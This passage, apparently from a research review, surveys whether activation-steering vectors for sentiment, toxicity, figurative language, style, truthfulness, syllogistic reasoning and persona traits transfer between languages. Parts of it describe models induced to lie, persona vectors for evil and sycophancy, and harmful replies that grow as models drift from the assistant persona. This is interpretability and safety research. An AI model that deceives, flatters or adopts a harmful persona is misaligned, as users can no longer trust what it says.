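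### Scaling the push to the target language

Laurent and colleagues conclude that α should depend on the target language, but they did not test this. One option is to choose α so that the added vector is as long as the target language's own sentiment vector. The table applies this to the pooled vector in Gemma-3, using 10,000 as a round figure for English.

| Target language | Length of own vector | Push at α = 1 | Push ÷ length of own vector | α for an equal length |
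|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Javanese | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

An α of 0.4 is lower than any value the researchers tried. At their chosen setting of 0.75, the push would be 3,750, still almost twice the length of the Javanese vector.

This scaling is appropriate only if the Javanese vector is short because Javanese activations vary less with sentiment. The vector may instead be short because the model doesn't capture the sentiment of many Javanese words. Suppose it captures the sentiment of only a fifth of the words on the list, with positive and negative words 10,000 apart as in English, and represents the rest as neutral. The average distance would then be 2,000, but the right shift for Javanese text would still be 10,000, so reducing α to 0.4 would make steering too weak.

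Another option is to scale the push to the length of the activation itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for different layers and models, using the formula

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to a length of 1. With α = 0.2, the push is always a fifth of the activation's length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also uses a fixed fraction, because otherwise the push depends unpredictably on the model and the length of the vector.

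Suppose a typical activation has a length of 100 in English and 40 in Javanese. A fixed push of 20 at right angles to the activation turns the English one by about 11 degrees and the Javanese one by about 27. The formula reduces the Javanese push to 8, so both activations turn by about 11 degrees. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) provides some support for matching the angle. In its experiments, changing the length of the steered activation while keeping the angle fixed hardly affected performance on the steering task, though it considerably affected the stability of the text.

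However, this formula changes almost nothing if Javanese and English activations have similar lengths, even though the two languages' sentiment vectors differ in length by a factor of five. It could also fail at tokens with massive activations, where ‖h‖ is very large. Owen and colleagues found such activations in Gemma-3-4B at some ordinary words as well as at the start of the text.

Experiments outside sentiment give mixed guidance on how large to make a steering vector. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its vectors in proportion to the activation length at each layer. A 2-billion-parameter model still produced incoherent text when steered at layer 24, where activations were about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, so using a fixed fraction of activation length is not necessarily safe. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) used the same coefficient for every language to improve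 performance on multilingual tasks. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points on all three benchmarks, although three of the nine languages got worse on one of them. Some kinds of steering may therefore not need separate tuning for each language.

A direct test for sentiment would add the English and Javanese vectors to the same Javanese prompts. It would use only the selected entries, rescale both vectors to the same lengths, and try several values of α below 0.5. If the English vector worked as well as the Javanese one, its length would have been the problem. If both worked poorly at every strength, the problem would more likely be the model's ability in Javanese.

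## Toxicity, style and figurative language

Steering away from toxicity might degrade less than steering sentiment in a language the model handles badly, because the model only has to avoid certain continuations, such as insults, threats and obscenities. The main evidence comes from fine-tuning and editing individual neurons, which are similar to steering vectors but not the same.

### Training on English, testing in 17 languages

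In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models on 24,576 English examples, each with a prompt, a toxic continuation and a harmless one. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the harmless continuation more likely relative to the toxic one.

They then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts meant to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages, and the perplexity of the text (lower is more fluent).

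| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

English examples alone greatly reduced toxicity in every model but made the output somewhat less fluent. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters but all of mGPT's.

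### How one neuron can act in many languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at the neurons of mGPT. Each layer of a transformer contains a block, called the MLP, that processes one token at a time. Every neuron in it has a key vector k, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream when it responds. For an input x, the output of the block is

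MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. A neuron whose key closely matches x therefore adds a large multiple of its value vector.

Converting a neuron's value vector into words shows which words the neuron promotes. One neuron in layer 13 makes "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud" more likely, along with the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda and *Politiker*, German for politician. If toxic prompts in Russian and German also match its key, the same neuron can contribute to toxic text in both languages. Other parts of the model presumably determine which of these words fits the language of the sentence.

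Li and colleagues used English data to find the neurons responsible for toxic text. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic English comments and picked the 100 value vectors most similar to the classifier's direction. Of the corresponding neurons, they kept those that were active, on average, while the model continued toxic English prompts. This left 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the activations of these 36 neurons lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content made the model continue "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The main results don't include perplexity for the edited model, and a model that writes gibberish would also score low on toxicity.

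These experiments use fine-tuning and neuron editing, and neither adds a steering vector extracted from English text. The neuron edit is similar to steering, though. Lowering a neuron's activation by γ changes its layer's output by −γv, where v is the neuron's output weight vector, so the edit in effect adds a fixed vector at every token. But this vector comes from the model's weights, and English text served only to select the neurons. A difference-in-means vector would also contain anything else that separates toxic from polite English, such as spelling or sentence length, so it might transfer less well.

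Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Suppose a neuron's key is (1, 0), a toxic English prompt gives x = (4, 1) and its Korean translation gives (1, 4). The neuron's activation is about 4 in English and 1 in Korean. Training that silences the neuron removes a strong push towards toxic words in English but only a weak one in Korean. If the Korean text is just as toxic, other neurons must be causing it, and English training may not have changed them.

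Li and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how often the activations for a sentence in another language were closest to those for its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages where this happened more often, with a correlation of 0.73. But of the 17 languages, the four with the smallest reductions also have the least text in mGPT's training data, so their small reductions could be due to poor alignment with English or to the model's poor ability in those languages.

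### No direct test of a detoxification vector

Steering vectors can reduce toxicity in English. For *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-2-large generated 10,000 texts, and GPT-4 rewrote the 500 most toxic ones politely. The vector was the difference in means between the polite and toxic versions. Adding it reduced the share of English prompts with a toxic continuation from 56.7% to 6.1% in GPT-2-large. Vectors made the same way reduced the share in Llama2-7B from 55.0% to 17.0%, though perplexity rose from 17.7 to 29.2.

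Testing such a vector on Korean or Hindi prompts would be fairly easy because the prompts and the classifier already exist, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) call the evaluation of such interventions across languages "still nascent".

Some recent work shows that models represent toxicity similarly enough across languages for a classifier trained in one language to detect it in others. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. Languages shared some of the features associated with toxicity, mostly in the middle layers, and features found in English helped to detect toxic text in other languages. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers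 trained on English did moderately worse in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian than classifiers trained on those languages. These results are about detecting toxicity and don't show whether steering transfers.

In their survey, Dan and colleagues are more pessimistic about transfer than the neuron results would suggest. They conclude that methods that work in English routinely do worse in low-resource languages and in morphologically rich ones, where a single word can take many forms. They also warn that directions for toxicity can be mixed up with sentiment, intensity or group identity. Removing such a direction could suppress legitimate dialect or a slur that a community has reclaimed.

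These conclusions are compatible with Li and colleagues' results. Their 17 languages are all high- or mid-resource, because Perspective API doesn't support the others, and even among these, toxicity fell most in languages related to English, such as Spanish and Dutch. The survey covers many methods, from data filtering to translation, and does not combine their results statistically. It therefore gives reason to expect weaker transfer in a language like Hausa but does not estimate how much weaker.

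### Metaphors, idioms, irony and sarcasm

Figurative language is a harder test of transfer than toxicity because the model has to produce a particular kind of expression, and the wording is often specific to one language. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* covers metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German.

For each language and category, the researchers computed a vector as the difference in mean activations between up to 500 figurative sentences and an equal number of plain image captions. They scaled it to the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer and added it to the activations of four models as they processed new captions. The prompt contained only an instruction to continue the sentence, with no mention of style. The researchers then used another language model to judge whether each continuation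 contained the intended kind of figurative language.

Across 408 combinations of model, category, source language and target language, steering raised the share of continuations in the intended category from 12.1% to 20.4%. There was a statistically significant increase in 233 combinations and a significant decrease in six. Random vectors of the same length had little effect.

In Qwen3-8B, steering also raised the share of continuations that the judge rated as largely incoherent from 1.5% to 20.9%. The share that were both figurative and reasonably coherent still rose, from 8.5% to 17.9%.

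#### Good sources and receptive targets

In Qwen3-8B, how well a language's vectors work in other languages differs from how well it responds to vectors from them. The table gives both as average gains in percentage points for metaphor, idiom and irony, the categories available in all six languages.

| Language | Gain when its vectors steer other languages | Gain when other languages' vectors steer it |
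|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| German | 6.7 | 19.4 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | −0.7 |

Bengali is the best source and the worst target, while German is the worst source and among the best targets. Part of the gap between them as sources arises because each source's average excludes its own language. Bengali's average therefore leaves out Bengali text, which almost no vector steers well, while German's includes it. If all sources were equally good, the target gains in the table would still give Bengali an average of 15.6 as a source and German 11.6, so the exclusion accounts for about 4 of the 16 points between them.

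The rest probably reflects the difference between reading and writing. A model only has to read metaphors that people have already written to produce a vector from Bengali, but it has to write its own to respond to a metaphor vector in Bengali. When explicitly asked for figurative language, Qwen3-8B produced it in 65.7% of its German continuations but only 20.8% of its Bengali ones. Ministral-3-8B produced it in 61.1% of its Bengali continuations and also responded better to steering there, with average gains of 4.4 to 8.7 points depending on the source language. The Bengali figures are less certain, however, because the judge was less accurate in Bengali than in the other languages.

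For refusal, low-resource languages made poor sources, probably because models seldom refuse in them. Human-written metaphors don't have this problem.

The model's weakness in Bengali does not explain all of these results. In Ministral, the Bengali vectors raised the rate in Bengali by 12.3 points, against an average of 5.0 for vectors from other languages, a ratio of about 0.4. But on German text in Qwen3-8B, vectors from every other language raised the rate more than the German ones did, by 14.3 to 26.3 points against 12.4. The German vectors for metaphor and irony came from only 200 examples each, so they may have been noisier, but English was nearly as poor a source with the full 500. The examples came from different datasets in each language, so differences between the datasets may partly explain how the source languages ranked.

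#### How much of the effect is specific to the category?

Figurative sentences may also be more emotional or informal than image captions, and a vector will capture those differences too. To check this, the researchers steered English and Chinese text with vectors averaged from the wrong categories, for example using idiom, irony and sarcasm to produce metaphors. The share of text in the intended category rose from 16.1% to 22.8%, compared with 25.3% for vectors from the right category. The wrong categories therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain that the right one did, and in Llama and Ministral the choice of category made almost no difference overall. Much of what transfers may be a general push away from plain description.

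A small experiment controlled for content by using new metaphor vectors made from 50 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". In Qwen3-8B, the Chinese vector raised the share of English continuations with a metaphor from 30% to 83%, and the English vector raised the share in Chinese from 49% to 83%. So the transfer of metaphor between English and Chinese does not depend on using captions as the contrast.

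### An English style in Finnish

Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, tested whether style vectors made only from English also work in Finnish, a morphologically rich language unrelated to English. They used Poro-34B, a model trained on both languages.

To collect examples of conversational style, the researchers searched podcast transcripts for passages with words such as "gonna", "yeah" and "dude". Another language model rewrote each passage in a formal style and in an exaggeratedly cheerful style, which they call "jolly". This produced 157 sets of three texts with roughly the same content. They added the resulting vectors at every layer, then rescaled each activation to its original length. They chose the steering strengths using only English answers.

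Poro then answered 100 questions in English and in Finnish. A judge model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one, in both orders, and chose the one that better matched the intended style. If its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

| Style | Steered answer preferred in English | Steered answer preferred in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Jolly | 98% | 96% |
| Conversational | 92% | 83% |

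Both English vectors worked in Finnish without adjustment. This is a counterexample to the idea that morphology alone prevents transfer, but Finnish is not a low-resource language for Poro, which was built to handle it.

The jolly style transferred almost perfectly, perhaps partly because the examples of jolly answers are full of exclamation marks and emoji, which are the same in both languages. The conversational vector came from passages chosen for English slang, but spoken Finnish has other ways of sounding informal, such as shortened pronouns, so the vector may have partly pushed the model towards English words that were of no use in Finnish. With only 100 questions, though, a gap of nine points could be largely due to chance.

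The scores are also a poor measure of the strength or quality of the effect. An answer wins whether it is slightly or much more conversational than the alternative. Leino and Karlgren found that the conversational vector sometimes damaged the Finnish, and one of the ungrammatical answers they show still counted as a win. They had no vector made from Finnish examples for comparison, so it is unclear whether a better one was possible.

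### Specific words or shared meaning

One might expect a trait to transfer well if it depends mainly on meaning and badly if it depends on particular words. Idioms should then transfer less well than metaphors, because an idiom is a fixed expression that often has no literal equivalent in another language, while a metaphor can usually be made from whatever words are available.

The figurative-language results provide a rough test of whether steering vectors transfer between languages. The table gives the transfer ratio and the gains averaged over models and target languages. The source can be any language other than the target, not only English.

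| Category | Gain from own vector | Gain from other languages' vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 17.8 | 17.2 | 0.97 |
| Idiom | 6.9 | 5.6 | 0.82 |
| Irony | 6.1 | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| Sarcasm | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

Idioms transfer slightly less well than metaphors. Their gains are smaller mainly because idioms are harder to steer, since most of the gap is present even when the vector comes from the target language. The ratio for sarcasm is low, but the effects are so small that it tells us little.

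A vector made from idioms therefore doesn't need to contain the target language's idioms. With a vector from Spanish idioms, for instance, Llama wrote in English that a boy "grinned from ear to ear". The vector only has to make the model favour idiomatic, or perhaps just less literal, expression, and the model can then supply an English idiom. Similarly, each toxic neuron promotes related words in several languages. The particular words matter more if the vector favours specific words of the source language, as the conversational one may have done, or if the model knows few suitable words in the target language.

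Toxicity probably includes both shared and culture-specific cases. A threat means much the same in any language, but some insults offend only people who know a particular culture. Li and colleagues used prompts translated from English as well as prompts written for a single culture, but they did not separately measure how much culture-specific toxicity fell. If English training, or an English steering vector, reduced toxicity only on the translated prompts, the average would overstate the protection for speakers of other languages.

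## Truthfulness and formal reasoning

A language model may repeat a popular misconception even when its activations distinguish the true answer from the false one. Truthfulness steering is meant to make the model give the true answer. No study appears to have extracted a truthfulness vector from English and used it to steer answers in another language. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that use activations to predict whether a statement is true, and from a study that used English data to steer logical reasoning in nine other languages.

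### What a truthfulness direction captures

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) took a truth direction from a classifier trained on activations for true and false statements. It scaled the direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activations made the classifier score them like the average true statement's. To test whether the model uses this direction, the study added it while the model processed a false statement, such as a wrong translation of a Spanish word, and checked whether the model then labelled the statement "TRUE". The statements were about Spanish words but written in English, so the experiment did not test transfer between languages.

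Such a vector makes the model accept a falsehood, the opposite of making it truthful. Steering a model towards truthful answers requires a contrast between true and false answers to questions. Kenneth Li and colleagues used this contrast in 2023 for inference-time intervention. They looked for attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) whose activations separate true from false answers, then shifted those activations towards the true side while the model wrote. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) notes that research on this method and its successors does not examine whether interventions learned in different languages share a structure that would let them transfer.

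Later work has also steered models toward honesty, which means saying what they believe, even if it is wrong. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* used a single direction to raise the rate of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2% on a test that instructs models to be dishonest.

Truth directions can vary even within one language. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found a truth direction that works for new topics and new types of statement, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models have no consistent one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction also depends on the layer, the task and the instructions in the prompt.

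### Reading truth in several languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models judged 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. It measured how often a true claim scored higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic. A classifier trained on the model's activations for the Arabic claims scored 0.871, so the activations contained information about truth that the model's answers did not reflect.

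One explanation is that the model represents truth along a different direction in Arabic. Suppose the model represents each claim as two numbers, and its verdict depends only on the first. In English, true claims lie at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0), so the verdicts are right. In Arabic, true claims lie at (5, 7) and false ones at (5, 3), so the verdict is the same for both. Adding the English truth vector, (4, 0), moves the Arabic claims to (9, 7) and (9, 3). This makes the model more likely to call any Arabic claim true, but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

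Ahmad and colleagues instead rotated and shifted the activations for each language to line them up with the English ones. They fitted this correction to 750 claims in both languages. It raised the Llama model's score in Arabic to 0.841 and closed 75% of the gap with English on average. The shift alone, which adds a fixed vector, produced 43% of the improvement. This vector represents the difference between two languages, as in Lim and colleagues' experiment, so its success doesn't show that a truthfulness vector would transfer.

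The models judged claims better in English than in other languages, by 0.046 on average. The researchers estimate that 0.026 of this gap comes from weaker information about truth in the activations for other languages, and 0.021 from the models making less use of the information they have. Steering is more likely to help with the second problem than the first.

Classifiers trained in English do less well when applied directly to other languages. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors of false answers in English and tested them in Arabic, and the reverse. In all six models, these detectors did worse than ones trained in the test language. Some of the detectors' inputs were token probabilities and measures of how activations change between layers, so the detectors don't provide a steering vector. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*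 (2026) reports similar losses when detectors trained in English are tested in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on all five languages together nearly removed the loss.

These results show that truth can be detected in several languages, but they don't show that steering works. In a small study reported in *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found that a classifier trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But adding the lie direction to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from dishonest runs never restored the truth in another eight. The perfect detection may also be misleading. In a related test across subjects, all the lies used the same role-play instructions, and Nyoma warns that the classifier may have detected these instead of deception.

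### Measuring truthful answers

TruthfulQA, the usual benchmark, has 817 English questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as why chameleons change colour. For *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate it into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They tested 12 Llama and Gemma models and trained another model to judge the answers. The six models trained to follow instructions averaged 76.5% truthfulness in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque.

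Surprisingly, the six base models scored higher on truthfulness in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English. This is because the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and base models gave uninformative answers more often in these three languages. The table shows the size of this effect for the base version of Llama-3-70B. The last column subtracts the uninformative share from the truthful share, which gives the share of answers that are both truthful and informative if every uninformative answer counts as truthful.

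| Language | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.2% | 95.8% | 40.0% |
| Spanish | 59.1% | 74.5% | 33.6% |
| Catalan | 58.8% | 74.5% | 33.3% |
| Galician | 64.1% | 75.0% | 39.1% |
| Basque | 48.2% | 94.2% | 42.4% |

Galician's 20-point lead over English disappears when answers must be informative as well as truthful. In *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) multiply the truthful rate by the informative rate, which would give 48.1% for Galician. That overestimates the share of answers that are both if uninformative answers automatically count as truthful. A steering vector that only made a model evasive in Galician would then appear to make it more truthful, so a test of transfer has to count the answers that are both truthful and informative.

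Some answers also depend on place or time. One question is about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States, which could change with the law. Of the 817 questions, 529 depend on context or time and 288 concern universal knowledge, and the instruction-following models did substantially better on the universal ones. The translators kept the American setting so that the questions would match across languages, and they translated most proverbs literally. A question about the benefits of eating an apple a day may therefore be less misleading in Basque, where the saying may be unfamiliar.

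When a question has several correct answers, a model may give different ones in different languages. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, gives the example of a dual citizen's nationality. He used steering vectors to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions more as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, and this usually worked on new questions. He applied the vectors only to English prompts, so the study doesn't test transfer between languages, but it shows that steering can change which answer a model tends to give. A "truthfulness" vector extracted from English might likewise push a model towards answers typical of English text.

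Translation quality seems to be a smaller obstacle. With machine-translated questions, the instruction-following models averaged 56.1% in Basque, almost the same as with professionally translated ones. However, about 100 answers in each comparison received a different label, often because of a synonym, so steered and unsteered answers should be compared on identically worded questions.

A direct test would compare English and Basque truthfulness vectors on the Basque questions. The universal questions would be the fairest place to start, because their correct answers don't depend on where the reader lives.

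### Steering syllogisms with English data

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whether or not the premises are true in fact. For example, this argument is valid although its conclusion is unbelievable:

- All plants are animals.
- All roses are plants.
- Therefore, all roses are animals.

A model that relies on its knowledge of roses may call the argument invalid. It may also accept "All flowers are plants, all roses are plants, therefore all roses are flowers", where the conclusion is believable but doesn't follow. This tendency to judge an argument by its subject matter is called the content effect.

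Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, tried to reduce the effect. They used GPT-4 to translate English syllogisms into six high-resource languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Chinese) and three low-resource ones (Swahili, Bengali and Telugu). Models had to label each syllogism valid or invalid. The main steering method has three steps:

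1. Average the activations for English syllogisms that the model judged correctly, separately for valid and invalid ones.
2. Train a classifier on English activations to predict whether a syllogism is valid.
3. For a new syllogism in any language, use the classifier's prediction to choose one of the two averages, c, and move the activation h towards it: h′ = h + α(c − h).

The averages cover many subjects, so most of what is specific to roses or animals should cancel out. If the classifier correctly classifies the first argument about roses as valid, steering moves the model's activation towards that of a typical valid argument, and the model should answer "valid" despite the odd conclusion.

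Maraia and colleagues set α to 1, so h′ = h + (c − h) = c. The formula thus replaces the activation with the chosen average, and the classifier's prediction largely determines the answer. When that prediction was right, the four main models answered correctly in 97% to 100% of cases outside English. But the classifier was less accurate outside English. For Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell from 91.7% in English to an average of 82.7% in the other languages.

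The table shows how many percentage points steering added to accuracy.

| Model | English | Six high-resource languages (average) | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 23.8 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.9 | 19.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 18.6 | 6.9 | −4.2 | −9.0 |

The study's headline gain of "up to +36%" is a relative increase, not 36 percentage points. Llama's average accuracy across ten languages, including English, rises from a reported 58.87% before steering to 80.34% after. But 58.87% is also the score for English alone. The ten languages average 57.8% before steering, so the gain is 22.5 points, or 39%.

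Steering worked nearly as well in the high-resource languages as in English. In Qwen and Gemma, it raised accuracy more in those languages than in English because accuracy started lower. The gains in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu were much smaller. Some of these figures need checking, because Gemma's reported accuracy after steering is 72.70% in both Bengali and Telugu, the same as its accuracy in English before steering.

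Maraia and colleagues measured the content effect as the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible conclusions and the other between valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions are equally plausible. In Qwen, the content effect fell from about 33 points to 2 in English and from about 35 to 9 in Swahili. But a model that always answered "valid" would score 50 points on this measure, the same as one that judged only by plausibility, so some of the reduction may come from correcting a preference for one answer. In Telugu, steered Mistral had an accuracy of 49.6% and a content effect of about 50 points, perhaps because the English classifier put nearly every Telugu argument in the same class.

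Two other methods used neural networks to predict the activation for an abstract version of each argument, such as "all X are Y". In Qwen and Gemma, one of them outperformed the averages in Swahili, with gains of 12.9 and 8.5 points. In Llama, that method failed even in English.

Steering with the averages did little harm to language modelling, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 2% in languages other than English. The neural networks raised it by 4% to 36%. But these tests left out Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, the languages in which steering might do the most damage.

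The study also claims partial transfer to other tasks, but gives results only for syllogisms. On reworded English syllogisms, Qwen's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 88.7%, which is evidence that the method works with new wording but not that it improves other kinds of reasoning.

### From valid arguments to true answers

The syllogism results give some reason to hope that truthfulness vectors would transfer too, because both tasks require a model to resist an answer that seems plausible. Negation, another formal property, also transfers well, although Nguyen and colleagues found that the English vector succeeded in adding it between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and language.

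But a model can judge an argument's validity from its wording alone, while answering truthfully depends on what the model knows. If it has never learned a fact, or can't retrieve it from a question in Basque, a general truthfulness vector can't supply it. A perfectly logical model would accept the conclusion that roses are animals if the premises implied it, and steering towards validity even works by removing the influence of the world knowledge that truthful answers need.

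The syllogism method also has only two possible answers, and a classifier chooses between them before the model replies. Truthfulness steering would be harder because an open question has many possible answers, and a vector that favours truth in general has to help the model find the right one. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, so the layers that worked for syllogisms may be wrong for facts.

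It is still reasonable to expect an English truthfulness vector to have some effect in German or Spanish, because models represent truth and validity fairly similarly in those languages and in English. The small gains in Swahili and Telugu give much less reason to expect an effect in low-resource languages, where models are also more likely to lack the facts.

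## Persona traits and the assistant persona

A vector for a character trait such as cruelty or flattery changes how the model treats the user, so unlike a truthfulness vector, it isn't limited by which facts the model knows. Researchers have extracted vectors for single traits and for the helpful assistant persona that chat models adopt by default. Nearly all of this work was in English, but one study extracted the assistant persona vector separately in 31 languages and compared the English vector with each language's own.

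### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the same basic method, which has three steps:

1. Instruct the model to be evil, for example, and have it answer a set of questions. Then instruct it to be harmless and repeat.
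2. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard answers that score too low on either.
3. Average the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract the harmless average from the evil one.

One of the questions is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A typical evil answer is to take the cash and return the wallet empty.

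Persona vectors also use difference in means, but the model writes the examples itself. For the refusal vectors, it only had to read requests that people had written. To produce a persona vector in Swahili, it has to write answers in Swahili that show the trait. If it writes Swahili badly, few answers will pass the judge and the vector may be noisy.

However, a model that writes poorly can still yield a usable vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at 17 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of training, when the model could barely write coherent text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished chat model. Later vectors generally had larger effects. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and still produce the same trait, though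 this evidence comes from training stages of one model, not from different languages.

### Why transfer can be better in one direction

Kim and Kang (2026) report that evil vectors transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round. This account comes from a summary of their paper, *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric*, in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*.

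A difference in noise between the vectors can explain such an asymmetry. If the languages share one true direction, the less noisy vector steers better in both, as in the earlier example of English and Dutch. The languages may also differ in how easily any vector can steer them, which would add to the asymmetry or offset it. Cosine similarity cannot explain the asymmetry, because it has the same value whether a vector is transferred from English to Swahili or from Swahili to English.

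Persona vectors should resemble refusal vectors in this respect because both depend on how the model responds in the source language, whereas the figurative-language vectors came from sentences people wrote.

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in how well models' representations of human values transfer between languages. It measured how accurately a classifier from one language recognises a value in another, then subtracted the accuracy of the target language's own classifier. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Qwen chat models, transfer ran mostly from the dominant languages to the others. In BLOOMZ-7B1, a model built for many languages, it was fairly balanced, except for languages with extremely little text. The asymmetry may therefore depend on the mix of languages in training, though these results concern recognising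 values, not steering with them.

### The Assistant Axis

A chat model can play many characters, but its developers train it to be a helpful AI assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates this default from the other characters. They worked in English with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They listed 275 roles, such as lawyer, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. The model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model identified the answers in which the model had fully taken on the role and no longer mentioned being an AI. The average activation over these answers is the role's vector. The researchers also averaged the activations when the model answered as itself, and defined the Assistant Axis as

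axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

This direction is close to the one along which the role vectors vary most. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits are at the other. The ordering of roles was almost the same in all three models. It also barely changed in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so the model seems to have learned most of this structure from ordinary text.

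Adding the axis to the activations makes a model less willing to take on other personas. Subtracting a little makes it more likely to claim to be the lawyer or researcher it has been told to play. Subtracting a larger amount often produces a mystical, theatrical style. Models also move along the axis without steering. Coding and how-to questions kept them near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own inner workings, moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues found that harmful and bizarre replies became more likely as models moved away from the assistant end.

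To prevent this, they proposed activation capping, which intervenes only when needed. Let v̂ be the axis rescaled to a length of 1, and let p = h · v̂ be the position of the activation h along it. With a threshold τ, the rule is

h′ = h + (τ − p)v̂ if p < τ, and h′ = h otherwise

For example, take v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. An activation of (2, 1) has p = 2, so capping adds one unit of the axis and gives (2.6, 1.8), exactly at the threshold. An activation of (3, 4) has p = 5, so capping leaves it unchanged. Ordinary steering would move both. However, capping depends on an activation's absolute position along the axis, so the threshold, as well as the direction, has to suit the language.

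### Thirty-one versions of the axis

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris repeated this extraction in English and 30 other languages, mainly in Qwen3-32B, which supports more than 100 languages. They sampled 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate them. The tested model answered the questions in each language, both in the roles and as itself. A judge model scored how fully it played each role, and only answers with the top score went into the role vectors.

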